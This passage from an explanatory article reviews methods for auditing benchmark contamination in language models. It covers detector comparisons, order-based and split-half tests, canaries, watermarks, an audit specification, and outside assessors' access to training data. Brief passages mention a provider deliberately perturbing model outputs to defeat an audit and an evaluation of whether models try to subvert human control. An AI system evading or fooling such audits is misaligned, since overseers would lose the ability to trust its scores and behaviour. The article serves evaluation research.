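Samuel and colleagues concluded that no detector tracked the shares. On the wording quiz, training on all of MMLU raised the score by four points, less than the six-point rise on the ARC-C test items, which the model hadn't trained on. With 100 questions per quiz, changes this small could easily be chance. The drop on GSM8K training items, from 0.60 to 0.37, is much too large to be chance, and it goes in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model answers multiple-choice questions, but the experiment didn't test this.

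Scores on the next-item quiz rose most for the ARC-C test items, though the model had again not trained on them. The completion test did no better. Before fine-tuning, it found four near-exact matches among ten HumanEval items, enough to call the benchmark contaminated under the rule from *Time Travel in LLMs*. After the model had trained on a quarter of HumanEval, the test found none.

The researchers were surprised that every Min-K% value fell after training, but the paper probably leaves out a minus sign, since it lists positive values and log-probabilities can't be positive. The drops would then mean that the text had become more probable, as one would expect. They also loosely match the share of each benchmark used in training, since the two benchmarks used in full had the largest drops. But the differences between the 0%, 25% and 50% rows are tiny, and an auditor rarely has a copy of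 the model from before the suspected training to compare against.

The detectors also disagreed across the study as a whole. The largest rank correlation between any two was 0.32, for the wording quiz and Min-K%, where 1 means two detectors put all the cases in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. If the minus sign is indeed missing, even this correlation is a form of disagreement, because higher quiz scores went with less probable text. The figures are rough, because small samples would weaken any correlation and the calculation mixes accuracies with p-values from several models. They don't show which detectors were wrong, but an auditor could reach different conclusions by choosing a different detector.

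### Three detectors on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2026, with models of up to 27 billion parameters. All three of their detectors need token probabilities, which gave the detectors an advantage over any black-box test, but only 201 of the 335 verdicts were correct, counting "uncertain" results as failures.

The Pythia experiments described earlier used held-out text from the same sources as the training text. For a harder test, Zarzecki and colleagues tested the detectors on three sizes of OLMo 2. Its developers had trained it on GSM8K's training questions but, according to Zarzecki and colleagues, not on those of MMLU or DROP. The table shows how many cases each detector flagged.

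| Detector | GSM8K training (seen) | MMLU and DROP training (unseen) | Test questions from all three (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 9 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 1 of 3 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| CoDeC | 1 of 3 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 9 |

LLM Dataset Inference flagged every set of training questions, whether or not OLMo 2 had trained on it. The method needs unseen data for comparison, and these tests used each benchmark's test questions. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test questions differ in difficulty or style, and that the detector responded to this difference rather than to exposure. The flags on MMLU and DROP are false alarms only if OLMo 2's training data didn't include those questions from another source, such as scraped web pages.

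Post-Hoc Dataset Inference gave 13 correct verdicts out of 18, the most of the three detectors, but 12 of them were for unseen data. A detector that never flagged anything would have been right 15 times. A nearly useless detector can therefore look reasonable by its share of correct verdicts when most of the data is unseen.

This detector failed mainly because benchmarks are small. It gets its comparison data by training a model to imitate the suspect text. To check whether it can separate seen from unseen data regardless of how good the imitations are, it also runs a blind classifier on the real and imitation text. With 2,000 documents from each source, that classifier distinguished real text from imitations with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so the imitations were poor. Only 12 of the detector's 32 verdicts were correct.

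When the imitations came from a model trained on nearly all the available text, the blind classifier's AUCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57. The detector was then correct in 23 of 32 cases, with no false alarms, but it missed 9 of the 16 seen cases. Most benchmarks are far too small to provide that much text.

LLM Dataset Inference also performed poorly on specialized models. It missed the training questions of MedQA-USMLE, a medical exam benchmark, in all seven medical models in the study. For Polish models, it often missed fine-tuning data when the comparison sets had only 1,150 to 1,600 examples.

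Zarzecki and colleagues also tried the method on models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data isn't fully public. The method flagged every family except Google's Gemma 3 for GSM8K's training questions, and the researchers infer that Google probably didn't train Gemma 3 on them. Comparing families is useful because a difference in style between GSM8K's training and test questions should affect all of them. But the method missed every medical model that had trained on MedQA-USMLE, so the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that Gemma 3 is clean.

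## What a more robust test would require

Premise 3 is the biggest problem for black-box tests, because an outsider can't measure how often a closed model would produce a suspicious output if it hadn't trained on the item. A more robust test therefore needs a false positive rate that the auditor can calculate without knowing anything about the model. One way to get this is to choose some detail of the benchmark at random before anyone trains on it. A model that never saw the benchmark can then match that detail only by luck, however capable it is.

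### Does the model prefer the published order?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) applies this idea to the order in which a dataset lists its items. If that order is arbitrary, a clean model should assign it no higher probability than a random shuffle. A model that trained on the file may assign the published order a higher probability, because it can memorize which item came after which.

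The basic test compares the probability that the model assigns to the whole dataset in its published order with the probabilities of random shuffles. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as likely as the published order) / (1 + number of shuffles).

If the model assigns two of 99 shuffled orders at least as high a probability as the published order, p = 3/100 = 0.03. For an uncontaminated model of any size or skill, the published order is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 orders, so it has a 3% chance of landing in the top three.

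The basic test can't give a p-value below 1 / (1 + number of shuffles), which is about 0.01 for 100 shuffles. It also needs the published order to beat nearly every shuffle. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version that cuts the dataset into "shards" of neighboring items, such as 50 shards of 20 items each. For each shard i, they compute

sᵢ = (log-probability in the published order) − (average log-probability over shuffles of the shard).

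These differences average out to zero for a clean model, so a t-test checks whether their mean is higher than chance would explain. The test can detect contamination even if the published order is only a little more probable than average in most shards. For a model trained on ten copies of 1,000 items from MNLI, a set of sentence pairs, the basic test gave its lowest possible p-value, while the sharded test gave 2 × 10⁻¹¹. However, the sharded test's guarantee is only approximate and requires the items to be independent of one another.

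Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, with between one and 100 copies of each. The sharded test detected all seven test sets with ten or more copies and none of the three with a single copy. At two to four copies, they report a detection rate of about 50%. They cite earlier work in which a single copy barely affected scores, but in the Hubble models a single copy sometimes raised scores.

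The paper's test needs token probabilities, so it is a gray-box test despite the "black box" in the title. It also requires the model to have trained on the items in their published order. It can't detect contamination if a developer shuffled the items before training, or if they were scattered across web pages in the training data.

The guarantee also fails if the published order isn't arbitrary. MMLU has 57 test files, and Oren and colleagues dropped 14 of them because the test flagged those files in BioMedLM or GPT-2. Neither model could have trained on MMLU, since BioMedLM's developers used only biomedical text and GPT-2 is older than the benchmark. The team suspects that the items in these files follow some pattern. Benchmark creators could prevent this with almost no effort by shuffling the items before release and saying so.

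In principle, the next-item quiz described earlier can apply the same idea with text alone. If the creators shuffled the dataset and the auditor draws the three wrong options from it at random, a clean model should be right 25% of the time. Llama 2 did no better than that on MMLU after training on all of it, but fine-tuning software usually shuffles the training examples, which would have removed the order that the quiz tests.

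### Publishing a random half of the items

A benchmark's creators can get a stronger text-only test by planning it before release. They write all the items together, choose half at random to publish, and keep the other half private. Later, they test each new model on both halves.

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items, and a model answers 78 of the 100 published items correctly and 64 of the 100 withheld ones. The gap is 14 percentage points. Across both halves, the model got 142 of 200 right, or 71%, so the standard error of the gap is

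√(0.71 × 0.29 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.064.

Dividing 0.14 by 0.064 gives z ≈ 2.2, and the two-sided p-value is about 0.03. If publication had no effect, about 3% of random splits would show a gap at least this large.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of comparing old items with new ones. Because the published items were chosen at random, the two halves can differ in age, style or difficulty only by chance, which the p-value accounts for. Lau and colleagues got the same protection by randomly choosing which datasets to fine-tune on, but this was possible only because they trained the models themselves.

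The gap also measures how much publication raised the score, which is what most people want to know. In the example, the best estimate of the model's score without that increase is 64%. The test doesn't show whether the model trained on the published file, on copies of it or on forum posts that discuss the answers, but all of these inflate the score.

The test misses any gain that spreads to the withheld items, as happened when Olmo 3 was trained on half of MuSR, so it gives a lower limit on how much contamination raised the score.

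The number of items is the main practical problem. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 to 26 points. The table shows how many items each half would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, if the model gets about 71% of all items right.

| True gap | Items needed in each half |
|---|---|
| 14 points | 165 |
| 10 points | 323 |
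| 5 points | 1,291 |
| 2 points | 8,071 |

With a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified, split into halves of 250 problems, an auditor could reliably detect only score gaps of about 11 points or more between the halves. Testing a model from before the benchmark's release can help show whether one half is easier. If an older model of similar ability scores four points higher on the published half, that half is probably a little easier, and the auditor can allow for this.

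The creators also have to keep half of their items private, so outsiders can't use those items or check them for errors. Each test sends the withheld items to the company that runs the model, and if the company later trains on them, they become contaminated. The method can't help with benchmarks whose items are all public already.

### Why control sets alone don't amount to proof

Most detectors can't rely on this kind of randomness, so auditors estimate their false positive rates from data that can't have been in the model's training set. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that no such estimate can prove that a commercial model was trained on particular data. They are concerned with court cases, in which a writer might want to show that a company trained on a particular article.

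A test's false positive rate for one article is the chance that the test would flag the model if the company had trained it on everything except that article. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times without the article. Outsiders don't have the data or the money to do that, so they run the test on other articles instead.

Zhang, Das and colleagues show with a simple example that the substitute can be completely wrong. Suppose a model trained without the target article gives it a suspiciously low loss (meaning it predicts the article well) in half of training runs, by chance, but always gives other unseen articles a high loss. An auditor who checks those other articles will estimate a false positive rate of 0%, although the true rate for the target is 50%.

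Choosing the comparison texts more carefully solves only part of the problem. Researchers can take the target texts from just before the model's training cutoff and the comparison texts from just after it, so that the two groups hardly differ in age. But this works only for texts published near the cutoff, and if the company scraped that source a year earlier, the training data would contain none of the target texts. Stated cutoffs are also unreliable, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data can include some later text.

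Another approach compares a published text with its unpublished drafts. Final versions tend to be better written, so a model may assign them a higher probability even if it never trained on them. The Data Contamination Quiz has the same weakness. Zhang, Das and colleagues use Harry Potter to illustrate a subtler problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked the hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages about him. Publishing a text changes what other people write, so removing it from the training data doesn't remove its influence.

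These objections are convincing reasons not to treat a detector's result as proof, but an audit can be useful without meeting a court's standard. Someone deciding whether to trust a benchmark score can reasonably act on a flag from a detector that rarely flags similar clean datasets. The problem in the loss example also affects a benchmark less than a single article, because a model's quirks on individual items tend to average out over hundreds of items, except for quirks that all the items share, as the false flags on new patents showed.

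### Markers, wordings and long quotations

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence. One is a random marker, often called a canary, which the creators hide in the text before publishing it. Suppose they draw the marker x at random from a set 𝒳 of possible strings. An auditor later ranks all of these strings by how probable the model finds them and flags the model if x is among the top k. If the marker had no influence on the training data, then

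false positive rate ≤ k / |𝒳|,

where |𝒳| is the number of possible strings. With a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities, so a true marker in the top 1% gives a false positive rate of at most 1%.

Ranking strings normally requires token probabilities, but the same reasoning applies to text output. If an auditor asks for the marker and collects 1,000 different nine-digit answers, the chance that a clean model produces the right one is at most one in a million, so a match would be extremely strong evidence of contamination. The lack of a match would mean little, because models rarely recite a string they saw only once or twice, and random digits are especially hard to guess from partial memory.

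The marker must be something nobody would quote, because a model can learn it from online discussion without ever training on the benchmark. The test can also miss contamination, since someone who copies only the questions to another site leaves the marker behind. Even a perfect match shows only that the model trained on text containing the marker, not how much the score rose.

Benchmark creators could apply the same logic to the wording of each item, which would fix the main flaw in Golchin and Surdeanu's quiz. They would write two versions of every item and flip a coin to decide which to publish. An auditor would then show the model both versions in random order and ask which one was published. A clean model might tend to pick smoother prose or option A, but it would still be right half the time on average, because neither style nor position would indicate which version was published. With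 200 items, it would get 117 or more right only about 1% of the time. The unpublished versions have to stay private, though, and the items have to be long enough to allow two natural wordings.

Watermarks also rely on a random choice. The creators use a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then rewrite the text to include more green words than usual. A model trained on enough of this text will slightly favor green words. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. That is a very large share for a benchmark. In the experiment by Oren and colleagues, all the test sets together made up about 0.1% of the training data, even with up to 100 copies of some of them.

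The remaining exception is long verbatim quotation, which needs no preparation. If an auditor tries |𝒫| prompts, and each could plausibly lead to any of |𝒰| continuations, the chance of getting the exact text by luck is roughly |𝒫| / |𝒰|. If a model continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", that is not evidence of contamination, because there is only one plausible continuation. For 50 tokens of unpredictable prose, |𝒰| is so large that the chance stays negligible even after thousands of prompts.

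This formula explains why some recitations are much better evidence than others. The end of a contest problem can plausibly be completed in only a few ways, whereas there are many plausible alternatives to the exact line numbers that Gemini 3 Flash gave for a code change. But nobody can count the plausible continuations, and the formula treats them as equally likely when they never are. It therefore gives a good reason to trust long, surprising quotations, but it can't provide an exact error rate.

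### A specification for an audit

Auditors have to use imperfect detectors for the many benchmarks that are already public, but they can design the audit so that a failed premise shows up in the results. The table lists seven requirements, the premises they protect and what it takes to meet them.

| Requirement | Premises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for every model, both seen and unseen | 1 to 4 | Suitable data is scarce, and the number of queries grows |
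| A cut-off fixed before testing | 4 | The auditor can't adjust it after a surprising result |
| Refusals reported as a separate outcome | 2 | The range of possible results gets wider |
| A check that the model is continuing the text | 2 | Someone has to read the replies, and some models drop out |
| Enough items for the smallest effect of interest | 4 | Many benchmarks are too small |
| Several detectors that rely on different premises | 2 and 3 | More queries and stricter cut-offs |
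| "Inconclusive" as a permitted verdict | 1 to 4 | Many audits will end without an answer |

Seen controls are texts that the model almost certainly trained on. If a detector can't identify those, a negative result on a benchmark doesn't show that the benchmark is uncontaminated. Wikipedia is the usual choice, but it is easy to detect because so many other sites copy it. A detector that identifies Wikipedia text may still miss a benchmark that appeared once in the training data. Benchmark questions that a developer has acknowledged training on, such as the GSM8K training questions for GPT-4, are a more realistic control.

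Control datasets the model hasn't seen show how high the detector scores on clean data. For closed models, Lau and colleagues replaced a universal cut-off with a baseline for each model, using data from 2026. This is the right approach, but two or three control datasets aren't enough. With two controls, a clean benchmark comparable to them would still get the highest score one time in three. An auditor needs at least 19 controls to reduce this false positive rate to 5%. If the model trained on some of the controls, the baseline will be too high and the audit will miss more contamination.

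Fixing the cut-off in advance matters because an auditor can easily run dozens of tests. With 40 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on clean data is 87%. Oren and colleagues reported 38 results from applying the order test to public models. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on Arc-Easy, a set of school science questions. Across 38 tests, clean models would produce at least one p-value that low about 4% of the time, so the researchers rightly treated the result as borderline. In their main experiments, they had also fixed the number of shards and shuffles in advance so that they couldn't pick the values that gave the best results.

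Refusals widen the range of possible results, so an auditor should report that range instead of counting refusals as failures to recall. The check on continuation would have stopped the audits of the two Claude models early. An auditor could, for example, decide beforehand to stop if more than a tenth of the replies in a pilot sample comment on the text instead of continuing it. Lau and colleagues say that a provider could also deliberately disrupt their method by making small changes to the model's output. An auditor might not notice this from reading the replies, but could detect it from an unusually low score on a seen control.

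Running several detectors helps only if they can fail for different reasons. Two quizzes that ask the model to identify the original wording will both give misleading results if the paraphrases are awkward, so their agreement adds little. A completion test and a comparison of scores on published and withheld items share far fewer weaknesses. The auditor must also decide beforehand how to combine the results. If any one of three flags is enough, and each detector has a false positive rate of 5%, the combined rate could be as high as 15%. Requiring all three flags would lower that rate, but the audit would then miss any contamination that even one detector misses. Most wording-based detectors would miss paraphrased test items in the training data, so at least one test should compare scores.

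A test's verdict should reflect how large an effect its results can rule out. Suppose a model scores 71% on 100 published items and 70% on 100 withheld ones. The 95% interval for the one-point gap runs from about −12 to 14 points, so publication could still have raised the score substantially, and the verdict should be "inconclusive". With several thousand items, the same gap could support the conclusion that publication raised the score by less than five points, which is more informative than calling the benchmark clean.

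### Searching the training data

Someone with access to the training data could look for the test items directly. Even full access to a model's weights wouldn't include that data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call access to training data, documentation and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. They point out that an auditor who sees only inputs and outputs can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, which makes refusals hard to interpret.

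*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more emphasis on the value of black-box access, which it considers the minimum for an informative audit because outputs are concrete evidence about the system people actually use. When testing for contamination, auditors can search the training data to show that it contained benchmark items, and can use black-box access to compare scores and see whether those items affected performance.

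The result of a search also depends on how it defines a match, since string matching can miss nearly all reworded duplicates. A developer's report of no overlap therefore means little unless the developer specifies the definition used. Oren and colleagues add that developers' own filters can fail because of software bugs, often cover only selected benchmarks, and require outsiders to trust the company.

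Casper and colleagues describe ways for outside auditors to check training data without taking a copy. Auditors could work in a secure room at the company, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Or they could write programs using mock data and have the company run them on the real data. The second option would suit contamination checks well, because a search program only needs to return the number of matches for each benchmark. The auditor would still need some assurance that the company had run the program on all the training data, including the data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

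Two leading developers have recently given outside assessors access. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic presents deep access for evaluators as the alternative to publishing commercially sensitive material, such as training information. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors.

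These arrangements could make a contamination search possible, but they were announced for other purposes. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert human control, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. Permission to study a model's behavior during training doesn't necessarily extend to searching its pre-training data for benchmark items. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

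Publication is a further obstacle. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Under similar terms, an assessor who found a benchmark in the training data might be able to announce the result but not show the matching documents. A developer would have less reason to withhold the number of matches and the rule for counting them, since these would reveal little about how it trains its models.
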